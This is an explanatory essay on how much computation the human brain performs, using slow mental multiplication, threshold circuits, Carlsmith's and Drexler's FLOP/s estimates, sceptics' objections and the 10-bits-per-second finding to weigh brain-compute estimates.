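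Binary numbers make multiplication easy to lay out. A ten-digit number takes up to 34 binary digits, or bits. A first layer of 34 × 34 = 1,156 gates multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, and each gate outputs 1 only if both of its bits are 1. The results form 34 rows, each shifted one place from the last, as in the pencil-and-paper method. Adding up the columns is harder, because a carry from one column can affect all the columns to its left.

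Threshold gates can add up a column of any height in two layers. In the first layer, one gate switches on if the column contains at least one 1, another if it contains at least two, and so on. The second layer adds the first gate's output, subtracts the second's, adds the third's, and continues alternating. The circuit writes the total as the column's digit, which is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 if the column holds three 1s and 1 − 1 = 0 if it holds two. Other patterns of plus and minus signs give the carries.

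Applying this method to every column at once reduces the 34 rows to 6, because a count of up to 34 takes six bits. Repeating it reduces the 6 rows to 3, then to 2. Five more layers can add the last two rows. The whole circuit has 12 layers and about 6,500 gates, and all its connections have the same strength.

Mathematicians have found circuits with even fewer layers. *Optimal Depth Neural Networks for Multiplication and Related Problems*, by Siu and Roychowdhury, reports that Hofmeister, Hohberg and Köhling had multiplied n-bit numbers in four layers, using a number of gates proportional to n². It then proves that three layers are enough. Hajnal, Maass and colleagues had already shown, in *Threshold circuits of bounded depth*, that no circuit of practical size can do it in two. Circuits built from the AND, OR and NOT gates that chips use need more layers as the numbers get longer, unless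 they use an impractical number of gates.

In one three-layer design, each bit's connection has a strength equal to the bit's place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so a gate's total input is the sum of the rows. That takes fewer than 5,000 gates for ten-digit numbers, and only about 330 for 368 × 457. But for ten-digit numbers the strongest connection would have to be nearly 10^20 times as strong as the weakest, which is impossible for synapses. Siu and Roychowdhury proved that three layers are enough even with much smaller strengths, though this takes more gates.

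| Circuit for two ten-digit numbers | Layers | Gates | Time at 5 ms per layer | Time at 20 ms per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths equal to place values | 3 | under 5,000 | 15 ms | 60 ms |
| Hofmeister, Hohberg and Köhling | 4 | some multiple of 1,156 | 20 ms | 80 ms |
| All connections equally strong | 12 | about 6,500 | 60 ms | 240 ms |

Even the slowest of these circuits would multiply ten-digit numbers in a quarter of a second. With one neuron per gate, the 12-layer version would use about one fifteen-millionth of the brain's neurons. Converting decimal digits to binary and back would take more gates but only a few more layers, since Siu and Roychowdhury showed that three layers are enough for division as well. In *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication*, Parekh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) designed shallow threshold circuits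 that multiply tables of numbers, and they expected brain-inspired hardware to make these circuits practical soon.

Real neurons are more complicated than threshold gates. Von Neumann pointed out that a neuron's response may depend on where its inputs arrive on the cell as well as on how many there are. But if neurons can do more than threshold gates, the same job should not take more of them or more time. A more serious difficulty is that real neurons make mistakes.

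### Could noise make such a circuit useless?

A neuron sometimes fires when it should not, or fails to fire when it should. If each gate in the 12-layer circuit went wrong once in 100 times, about 65 of the 6,500 gates would fail in each multiplication, and the answer would almost never be right. Slow neurons could do exact arithmetic if they were reliable, but perhaps they are too noisy.

Von Neumann had already asked, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His solution was redundancy. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) describes two schemes, the first of which combines three unreliable networks with devices that compare their outputs. The simplest version of the idea is a majority vote. If three copies fail independently, each 1% of the time, two or more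 are wrong together only about 0.03% of the time.

The device that counts the votes can also fail, but threshold gates handle this well because they can take many inputs, and real neurons have thousands. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, Warren McCulloch, who helped invent the threshold model of the neuron, blamed one of von Neumann's difficulties on his use of neurons with only two inputs. McCulloch wrote that a network's ability to compute without error begins at three inputs per neuron and rises rapidly with more.

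Hajnal and colleagues proved a result that bears on shallow multipliers. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute very little reliably if their AND, OR and NOT gates are unreliable. With threshold gates, however, a shallow circuit with unreliable gates can compute anything that a shallow circuit of reasonable size can compute with reliable ones.

Suppose that 100 neurons do the work of each gate, and that an extra layer of voting follows every ordinary layer. The 12-layer multiplier would then need roughly 1.3 million neurons, or about one in 77,000 of those in the brain, and would take between 0.12 and 0.48 seconds. If the neurons were so noisy that each gate needed 1,000 of them, the circuit would use about one in 7,700. Redundancy on this scale multiplies the work in each step by a few hundred or a few thousand, but the gap to be explained is a factor of more than a million billion.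 Noise would matter more if many neurons tended to fail together, because voting works only when most of the copies are right.

### What is missing is the wiring

The brain's neurons are numerous, fast and reliable enough to form a fast multiplier. Nobody has found such a circuit in the brain, and the time people take to multiply suggests that they do not have one they can use.

A conventional computer needs only one multiplier, because its program can send it any pair of numbers from memory. By contrast, the brain has no stored program as such, and its methods are implicit in its structure, as Kurzweil wrote in a 2012 foreword to von Neumann's book. The connections that recognise faces cannot switch to multiplication for 40 seconds and then switch back. Much of the brain's capacity may therefore be unavailable for a task that its connections do not already serve.

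As Moravec's account implies, people are born without a multiplier because there was no selection pressure for one. Lack of space in the genome is probably not the reason. Kurzweil estimated that the human genome contains 30 to 100 million bytes of unique information, and noted that it describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once and repeats the pattern billions of times. A list of the roughly 90,000 connections in the 12-layer multiplier would fit in about 150,000 bytes, and because the pattern is so regular, a few rules could describe it in much less.

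Learning could in principle supply the missing connections, but multiplication is hard to learn by example. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so someone who practised one pair a minute for eight hours a day would need more than four and a half years to see each pair once. Knowing that an answer is wrong also does little to show which connections to change, because a digit in the middle of the product can depend on every digit of both numbers.

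People instead learn a small table of single-digit products and a procedure for combining them, which they can follow in words. Von Neumann's lectures suggest why this is slow. He described how one computer can imitate another by following a "short code", in which each instruction for the imitated machine may require many operations by the real one. He thought human mathematics might be a "secondary language" of this kind, built on whatever language the nervous system uses. On that view, a person multiplying 368 by 457 is using one kind of machine to imitate another, and each step of the procedure may take many operations in the nervous system.

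Imitation makes each step require more operations, but von Neumann did not estimate how many more. When one conventional computer program interprets another, the overhead is often a factor of ten to a few hundred. Even if the brain's overhead were a factor of a million, a gap of more than a billionfold would remain unexplained. Either the brain's overhead in imitating a calculator is far greater than a million, or most of its 10^15 operations per second have nothing to do with the multiplication.

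## Carlsmith and Drexler: a cheap task cannot show how much computation the brain's hardest tasks need

In a part of the report headed "Making up some numbers", Joseph Carlsmith wrote that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in the head uses many spikes and a lot of energy but requires only one FLOP. The effort a brain puts into a task can therefore be a very poor guide to how much computation the task needs. Carlsmith's explanation was that "the brain was not optimized to multiply large numbers or play board games". Recognising objects, such as predators and food, seemed to Carlsmith a better test of what the brain can compute. In a note, Carlsmith thanked Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, for discussing the point.

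Carlsmith's example, multiplying two standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, is more extreme than 368 × 457. Each number holds about seven decimal digits, so multiplying them by the school method takes roughly 150 arithmetic steps. At 0.6 steps per second, that is more than four minutes, in which a brain with the capacity credited to it would perform about 2.5 × 10^17 operations. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, about one attempt in 2,000 would give the right answer.

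### What Carlsmith estimated

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do. His examples include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and solving a set of Putnam mathematics competition problems within six hours. The estimate does not have to cover an imaginary brain that combines every person's best skills. He assumes that the computer has enough memory, can move data fast enough, and runs the right software, which may be very hard to create.

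Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do the brain's tasks, and put the chance that they require more than 10^21 at under 10%. He gave more detailed odds for one method, which is to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. He put about a 45% chance on this needing less than 10^15 FLOP/s, 30% on 10^15 to 10^17, and 25% on more. He gave no such odds for the minimum computation needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, because that depends on how efficient the best possible programs are.

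The report explains the difference with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You know of only one such bridge. If it is brick, you can count the bricks, and if it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough. You still wouldn't know the minimum number needed, because you studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

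Slow multiplication cannot refute the conclusion that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks. A critic would have to find a task that needs more computation than that, and multiplication needs almost none. Slow multiplication could count only against the stronger claims that the brain's tasks require about 10^15 FLOP/s or that the brain has that much capacity.

### The most demanding task sets the budget

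Every task has a minimum cost, which is the fewest FLOP/s with which any program could do it as well as a person does. A budget that covers all the tasks has to cover the most expensive one:

**smallest sufficient budget = highest minimum cost among all the tasks the brain can do**

A computer that matched the adult who takes 40 seconds over 368 × 457 would need one FLOP every 40 seconds, or 0.025 FLOP/s. The smallest sufficient budget must therefore be at least 0.025 FLOP/s, which rules out no plausible estimate. Adding more tasks that need little computation, such as long division or tic-tac-toe, would not show that the budget is small, because if a single other task needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the budget is at least that large. Someone would have to show that every task needs little computation, including the ones that no program can yet do.

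Carlsmith reasoned in the same way about people with parts of their brains missing. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. A very small number of people lack one, and in some reported cases their intelligence is only mildly affected, if at all. But Carlsmith did not cut the estimate by 80%, because other tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, may depend on the cerebellum. He expected that people could devise tasks that need most of the brain.

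This argument shows that one kind of evidence doesn't rule out a high estimate, but it gives no reason to believe the estimate. Perhaps every task needs little computation, and the brain does them all inefficiently. This seems to be true of chess, since a program with about 70 MIPS can play at roughly Kasparov's level. Anyone who infers from the brain's activity that its hardest tasks need something like 10^15 FLOP/s has to assume that the brain does at least some of them efficiently.

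According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, expected that for at least one task, on some inputs, the brain uses a substantial portion of its resources and a method within a factor of 10 or 100 of the best possible. Suppose the brain has a capacity of 10^15 FLOP/s and uses half of it on a task that it does with 1% of the greatest possible efficiency. Even the best possible program would then need 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s for that task. If Christiano is right, the least computing power that could do all the brain's tasks is probably within a few hundredfold of the brain's capacity.

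Christiano gave two examples from computing. Many algorithms that computers ran in the 1960s, such as those for sorting, were already close to the best possible. Even a crude algorithm can be nearly optimal on some inputs. For example, trying every combination of values is a crude way to find out whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be true, and it takes about 2^n steps. Cleverer methods are far faster on many formulas, but computer scientists roughly agree that no method does much better on all of them. The brain can do so many tasks, on so many inputs, that Christiano's claim requires it to be nearly optimal on only a small proportion of them.

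These examples are weak because they count the steps of an algorithm, while the gap in arithmetic comes from how many operations the brain uses for each step. A person who tried every combination by hand might take nearly as few steps as possible, but the brain could use as many operations on each one as it does on a step of multiplication, up to 1.6 × 10^15. The same is true of long multiplication, whose 25 steps for 368 × 457 are not far more than other written methods need. Christiano's claim is more plausible for something that neurons do directly, such as seeing, than for a procedure that a person follows consciously. He did not name a particular task, and Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

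### Object recognition as a better test

Carlsmith used the functional method to turn object recognition into an estimate for the whole brain. He started with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, it picks the right category about 95% of the time, which is roughly as good as a person. Each image takes about 10^9 FLOPs. People can recognise about ten images per second, so a computer running the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

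The calculation then needs two more numbers. One is a correction for what the network cannot do. People recognise many more than 1,000 kinds of object, and they cope better with unfamiliar kinds of photograph. The other is the share of the brain that does the equivalent work:

**whole-brain estimate = 10^10 FLOP/s × correction ÷ share of the brain**

Carlsmith estimated that the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes, contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that the primary visual cortex (V1), where most of these signals first arrive, contains 0.3% to 3%. He then guessed how much of this tissue's capacity goes to recognising objects.

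| Case | Capacity used for recognition | Share of the whole brain | Correction | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

All three cases start from the same 10^10 FLOP/s, so the whole range, a factor of about 30,000, comes from the correction (a factor of 100) and the share (a factor of about 300). Carlsmith had some basis for the smaller corrections. The network takes only about 150,000 input values, compared with the eye's million nerve fibres, which suggests a factor of nearly 10. A network that handles unfamiliar photographs better needs about 100 times as much computation. He admitted that he had more or less made up the factor of 1,000. In a shorter summary, *New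 Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) called his estimates of both numbers "very made-up".

Recordings from neurons give a little evidence about the share of V1 that recognition uses. Carlsmith drew on Cadena and colleagues (2019), who recorded from 307 neurons in the V1 of monkeys looking at pictures. The picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons. In that half it explained about 28% on average, and networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that. Multiplying one half by 28% by one half gives 7% of the variation across all the neurons. If recognition used 7% of V1 rather than 1%, the highest estimate would fall from 3 × 10^17 to about 5 × 10^16.

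But predicting 7% of the variation in a neuron's activity doesn't mean doing 7% of its work. V1 does much more than help to recognise objects. In mice, its activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a virtual maze. Carlsmith compared the difficulty to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may not have a sensible answer, even one as cautious as "at least a millionth".

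The estimate also depends on which visual task we choose. EfficientNet-B2 gives one label to a whole photograph. EfficientDet-D7, which locates each object in a photograph, uses 3 × 10^11 FLOPs per image, 300 times as many as EfficientNet-B2. Using it with the same shares and corrections would give estimates from 3 × 10^15 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

To get an estimate well above 10^17 FLOP/s, one has to assume that recognition as good as a person's needs about 1,000 times the network's computation and yet uses only about 1% of V1. Carlsmith took this as weak evidence that his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not much too low. People who doubt the estimates because of slow arithmetic worry instead that the range is too high. The network is weaker evidence against this, because without the guesses it shows only that the brain does something for which a good program uses 10^10 FLOP/s, and a better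 program might use less.

### Is it circular to say that the brain is bad at multiplication?

Carlsmith set multiplication aside because the brain was not optimised for it. This reasoning could be circular. We call the brain inefficient at multiplication because it appears to use 4 × 10^16 operations on a product that needs one FLOP, but that figure is based on the disputed capacity of 10^15 operations per second. If the brain could perform only one operation per second, it would be multiplying about as efficiently as the school method allows.

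Comparing two tasks avoids the problem, because the same brain does both. A program needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to recognise images as fast as a person does, and 0.025 FLOP/s to multiply as fast as a person does. The first number is 4 × 10^11 times the second, whatever the brain's capacity. Some of the difference might be because more of the brain works on seeing. But even if seeing used a thousand times as much of the brain as multiplying, each part used for seeing would still do 400 million times as much useful computation as an equal part used for multiplying. Moravec's 1991 comparison of seeing with arithmetic gave a similar ratio, 10^12.

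Even without knowing the brain's capacity, we can therefore say that it is far worse at multiplying than at seeing, but not that it sees efficiently. Evolution had a long time to improve vision, as Moravec argued, but it had to work with slow, unreliable cells, limited energy and a skull of limited size, and it could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith listed these constraints among the reasons a computer might do the brain's work with less computation than his estimates suggest. The 10^15 FLOP/s credited to the brain is 100,000 times the network's 10^10. Some of that difference could be work that the network leaves out, some could be computation in the rest of the brain, and some could be waste.

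Carlsmith also considered defining a machine's capacity as the FLOP/s needed for the most demanding useful task that an ideal programmer could make it perform. Applying this definition to the brain requires deciding what counts as programming it. If only teaching and practice count, the brain's ways of learning limit its capacity, and neurons that no training can recruit for a task add nothing to that capacity. If changing the connections directly also counts, the capacity includes whatever rewired neurons could do, such as multiplying quickly as threshold circuits. Carlsmith thought some limit on rewiring was necessary, since enough of it would turn the brain into a different device, but he did not work out where the limit should be.

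### How Drexler matched programs to brain activity

Drexler had made similar comparisons in a 2019 report, using programs that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text. For each task he estimated what fraction of a 10^15 FLOP/s computer the program would need to work at about human speed, and what fraction of the brain's activity goes to the equivalent task. If the first fraction is smaller than the second, the computer has the greater capacity.

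To estimate the second fraction, Drexler used "immediate neural activity", his informal measure of the brain activity that could be contributing to a task at the time. This measure differs from the size of a brain region, because a large region may be fairly quiet during the task.

Carlsmith gives Drexler's numbers for speech and translation. Baidu's speech recognition program, Deep Speech 2, transcribes speech about as accurately as people do and uses roughly 10^9 FLOP/s, a millionth of the computer's capacity. Drexler assumed that the same job takes more than 0.1% of the brain's activity, so the computer would be at least 1,000 times as powerful as the brain. Google's translation program uses about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler assumed that this takes 1% of the brain's activity, so the computer would be 100 times as powerful. The table also includes multiplying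 368 by 457, with an assumed share of 1% for illustration.

| Task | Program's cost (FLOP/s) | Assumed share of the brain | Implied capacity of the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | more than 0.1% | less than 10^12 |
| Translating a sentence per second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
| Multiplying 368 by 457 in 40 seconds | 0.025 | 1% | 2.5 |

All of Drexler's comparisons put the computer ahead by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity. This conclusion can hold even if his estimates of each task's share of brain activity are quite wrong. The speech comparison would imply that the brain has more than 10^15 FLOP/s only if transcribing took less than a millionth of the brain's activity. That is the activity of about 100,000 average neurons out of 100 billion, which seems far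 too few for understanding speech.

The figure in the last row is absurdly low, as was the estimate from Moravec's method when arithmetic was the sample, and no plausible share would raise it enough. The calculation assumes the brain is as efficient as the program, so it underestimates the brain's capacity when the brain does a task inefficiently. Drexler avoided this problem with arithmetic by choosing other tasks, but a milder form of it may affect those too. People learn to translate, often as adults, and evolution is unlikely to have shaped the brain for it. If the brain is a hundred times less efficient at translation than Google's program, its capacity would be 10^15 FLOP/s, not 10^13.

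Drexler's estimate from speech and Carlsmith's highest estimate from vision differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The brain may be much better at seeing than at transcribing speech, or the assumed shares of the brain used for each task may be wrong, and the calculations cannot distinguish between these explanations. A task of the kind Christiano had in mind would be a much better test. It would use so much of the brain that the assumed share could hardly be off by a factor of 100, and the brain would do it well enough not to waste most of its capacity.

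## Sceptics: the estimates count activity that does no useful computation

Carlsmith and Drexler explained why a task that needs little computation cannot refute a high estimate, but some sceptics doubt that the estimates measure computation. A spike through a synapse may not help a person work anything out, yet the estimates usually count it as if it does. If nearly all of the 10^15 events per second contribute nothing, it is not surprising that people multiply slowly.

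### Can a brain have a FLOP/s rating?

This doubt surfaced in an argument on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI. In an essay there, *Brain Efficiency: Much More Than You Wanted to Know*, Jacob Cannell had estimated that the brain performs roughly 10^14 to 10^15 low-precision multiply-adds per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. He also argued that the brain comes close to the best that a practical 10-watt computer could do. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was impressed by the essay but felt unable to judge it, announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*.

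More than 100 comments followed. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel named four winners: Steven Byrnes, Ege Erdil (who wrote about Moravec's paradox the next year), and the users DaemonicSigil and spxtr. Much of the contest was about the energy that wires and switches must lose as heat, and it left Gietelink Oldenziel much more sceptical of Cannell's physics. The result does not settle how to count the brain's operations.

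One commenter on the award post raised the more basic objection that FLOP/s and synaptic operations per second are different kinds of quantity. A machine rated at a million FLOP/s can multiply or add a million pairs of numbers every second and return the results. Anyone can check the rating by supplying numbers and timing the answers. A count of synaptic operations does not predict any such result, even if the brain needs every operation for what it is doing.

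By this definition, an adult who needs 40 seconds to work out 368 × 457 has a rating of 0.025 FLOP/s. The ratio of 4 × 10^16 between the operations credited to the brain and the multiplications it completes then compares events inside the brain with results outside it. There would be no more reason to expect these to match than to expect a car's speed to match the number of explosions in its engine.

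Another comment in the dispute compared the brain to a container of gas. Simulating the gas might take 10^15 FLOP/s, but that does not mean the particles are doing that many. The count for a real gas would be far higher. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, each of which collides with others several billion times a second. Counting each collision as one operation would give about 10^32 operations per second, 10^17 times the estimate for the brain.

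Cannell answered that we rate chips by their capacity even when programs waste it. A graduate student's first neural network may contain many units it doesn't need, and the chip running it may spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Engineers still quote the chip's full FLOP/s, partly because useful FLOPs are hard to measure. Cannell likewise treated 10^15 synaptic operations per second as the capacity of the brain's hardware, regardless of how well its software uses them.

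The critic argued that a programmer can give a chip any numbers and choose what to do with them, but nobody has that control over neurons. Cannell replied that brains gain flexibility in another way, by strengthening, weakening and growing synapses, while the circuits of a graphics chip never change. He also pointed out that such chips reach full speed only on certain kinds of work, because they can calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory.

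The V100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, shows how large that restriction is. Carlsmith lists it at about 10^14 FLOP/s. Its main memory can move about 900 billion bytes per second. Multiplying a new pair of 16-bit numbers means reading four bytes and writing two, so the chip can multiply at most 1.5 × 10^11 such pairs per second, less than a five-hundredth of its listed speed. It gets near 10^14 only when it can use each number many times after fetching it, as it does when multiplying large tables of numbers.

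So a strict version of the sceptics' definition would disqualify the V100 as well. A looser version would still separate it from the brain, because an outsider can observe the chip performing nearly all its rated operations on at least one task, multiplying large tables of numbers. Nobody has found a task on which an outsider can observe a brain performing 10^15 operations of any kind. Cannell's reply shows that waste is compatible with a high capacity, but he inferred the brain's capacity from its parts, whereas engineers have demonstrated the chip's.

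The objection is weaker against an estimate of what a computer needs to imitate the brain. The commenter on the award post made this point too, and praised Carlsmith for asking how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms instead of how much the brain performs. We can estimate the FLOP/s needed to simulate the gas, even though the gas itself has no FLOP/s rating.

### How much does one spike compute?

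Cannell treated a synaptic event as a multiply-add because a synapse stores a strength, or weight, applies it to the incoming signal, and adjusts it as the brain learns. Artificial neural networks need the same operations, and they work best if the stored weights have about eight bits of precision. Cannell was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had asked how the brain could be anywhere near the physical limits of efficiency when transmitting one spike takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cells then have to pump back. Cannell conceded that a synapse would be extremely wasteful if it did no more than a single logic gate.

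An eight-bit multiplier needs roughly 300 gates, so someone who thinks each spike does the work of one gate, rather than a whole multiplier, would put the brain's capacity a few hundred times lower than Cannell did. That would be a large correction, but it would still leave a gap of about 5 × 10^12 instead of 1.6 × 10^15.

Byrnes agreed with Cannell that the brain's cortex is a general-purpose learning system, but doubted that everything it does is fundamentally the same as the multiply-adds of deep learning. A synapse might also do everything Cannell described without the result mattering. Engineers routinely remove many of a trained network's connections with little effect on its answers, and one of Cannell's critics expected the same to be true of neurons.

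### Counting the parts of a known chip

Carlsmith proposed a test for methods that estimate the brain's speed by analogy with computers. A sound way of counting operations should give the correct speed for a chip whose speed we already know.

Suppose an engineer from another civilisation found a V100 and tried to estimate its speed from its parts. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

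The discrepancy is even larger for an older chip, the 6502, which ran the Apple II and early Atari games and has a few thousand transistors. Emulating it transistor by transistor has taken about a million times as much computation as the chip itself provides. An engineer who knew only how much computation the emulation took would overestimate the chip's computing power about a millionfold.

Activity alone can reveal little about computation, as a study of the same chip showed. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated 6502 as it ran video games. They could record every transistor and disable any one to see which games stopped working. According to Carlsmith, they found interesting patterns in the data but no useful description of how the chip processes information. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of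 the brain's neurons at once, so they have even less chance of telling from activity alone how much of it matters.

If estimates of the brain's capacity contained errors as large as these, it would be far less powerful than people usually suppose:

| Assumed overcount | Corrected capacity (operations per second) | Operations per arithmetic step, whole brain engaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
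| 200,000, as for the V100 | 5 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^9 |
| 1,000,000, as for the 6502 | 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^9 |

A brain that performed 5 × 10^9 operations per second would be far slower than a modern phone, but it would still have billions of operations available for each arithmetic step. To remove the gap, the overcount would have to be about 8 billion times as large as the one for the V100.

### Would the brain's error be as large?

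The V100 error arises partly because a transistor does far less than a FLOP. A circuit that multiplies two numbers takes thousands of transistors, or more than ten thousand at high precision. The remaining error, a factor of perhaps 20 to 100, comes from transistors that store or move numbers, control other transistors or sit idle.

The usual brain estimate avoids some of this problem because it includes only spikes that occur, whereas the chip's count includes every transistor on every tick, even those that do not switch. If we counted the brain the same way, we would assume that every synapse receives 100 spikes a second, because some neurons can fire that fast, and the total would be 10^16 to 10^17 a second instead of 10^15. A spike also counts for more than a transistor's switching, because a computer needs a whole addition to model it.

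Other parts of the error probably apply to the brain too. Many spikes must be carrying signals between regions, holding information for later or keeping the body running. If these spikes make up the same share of the brain's activity as the corresponding transistors do of the chip's, the estimate for the brain would fall by a factor of 20 to 100, to between 10^13 and 5 × 10^13. That is still within Carlsmith's main range, near the bottom.

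The sceptics have a stronger case if the question is how many multiplications the brain's neurons could do after being rewired for the task. The 12-layer threshold circuit that multiplies two ten-digit numbers has about 90,000 connections, so one multiplication takes about 90,000 synaptic events if every connection carries a spike. A brain with 10^15 such events per second, wired entirely into these multipliers, would do about 10^10 multiplications per second. This is 100,000 times less than the credited figure, a correction about as large as the one for the V100. Better circuits might use fewer spikes, but unreliable neurons would need spare copies, which would add spikes.

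So the same brain could reasonably get a figure of 10^15 or 10^10, depending on what we want to know. Simulating each synaptic event takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, while a calculator built from synaptic events would do about 10^10 exact multiplications per second. The V100 also has two figures. Simulating its transistors would take at least 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which would be enough to do anything the chip can do, but a more efficient program would need only 10^14.

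Carlsmith distinguished several things that people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain: the number needed to do its tasks by any method, the number needed to do them in a brain-like way, the number needed by a program that engineers could realistically find, or a number based on some other analogy with the ratings of computers. The V100 example counts heavily against the last use, but much less against the claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, because if that estimate is an overcount, fewer FLOP/s would do.

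There is also evidence that a millionfold correction would be too large. It would put the whole brain's capacity at 10^9 operations per second, which is only as much as Moravec's program used to match the retina, and a tenth of what Carlsmith's network uses to recognise ten images a second. Google's translation program used 100 times that capacity to translate one sentence per second. Better programs may need much less, as happened in chess, so these figures do not prove that the brain's capacity exceeds 10^9. But applying the full correction means assuming that the brain does all its work with no more computation than engineers have needed for small parts of it.

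### Ten bits per second

People are slow at more than arithmetic. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (*Neuron*, 2024), Zheng and Meister gathered measurements of human performance going back most of a century and concluded that people get through about 10 bits of information per second at almost any deliberate task. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits per second amounts to choosing one of about 1,000 equally likely actions every second.

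Typing shows how the calculation works. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability, and slow down sharply if they have to copy random letters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't change the text.

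Fingers might be what holds the typist back, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so knowing which one it is takes 65 bits. Tommy Cherry needed about 5.5 seconds of study in a record solve, or 11.8 bits per second, and spent only slightly longer turning the cube. Other tasks gave these rates:

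| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising 1,467 binary digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when one of several lamps lights up | about 5 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

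The figure of 10 bits per second is clearly rough. The rates for speech and reading are three or four times as high, although Zheng and Meister note that the speech figure still includes some of the redundancy of language. The 7 bits per second in their table for the video game Tetris seems too low. They allow 36 equally likely placements for a piece, which is 5.2 bits, and say that the best players place three or four pieces a second, which makes 16 to 21 bits per second. But these differences matter little beside the contrast Zheng and Meister wanted to explain.

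Each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second in total. Roughly 10^8 bits therefore come in for every bit that a person uses. A spike carries about two bits, so a single neuron in the cortex that fires a few times a second can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the entire person uses.

A sceptic can easily use Zheng and Meister's result against brain-compute estimates, though they did not set out to refute them. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and its owner achieves 10 bits per second, each bit takes 10^14 operations. People would then be extremely inefficient at everything they do on purpose, so calling multiplication an unfair test would not explain the inefficiency. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that most of the 10^15 operations do no useful computation.

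Zheng and Meister also rejected noise and spare circuits as explanations for all the activity. They cited evidence that the brain doesn't have to average over many noisy neurons, because a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal when a feature arrives to within a millisecond, and one neuron in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as well as the whole monkey can. A small stroke in the visual cortex can also leave a person blind in one part of the visual field, which would not happen if the brain kept many spare copies of the same circuit.

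The decisions themselves don't seem to need many neurons either. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of how monkeys make simple choices. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Zheng and Meister do not know why people can nevertheless follow only one train of thought at a time.

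### What the bit rate leaves out

The main objection is that the finding ignores most of what the nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. The university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) repeated the objection. But Sauerbrei accepted the finding for conscious tasks, calling that argument "pretty airtight".

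In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle tried to quantify some of the missing activity and estimated that describing the body's basic posture alone would take about 465 bits per second. That is nearly 50 times the rate for typing but, if we take one operation per bit, still less than a trillionth of the 10^15 operations per second credited to the brain. Angle works at Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in fast connections to the brain.

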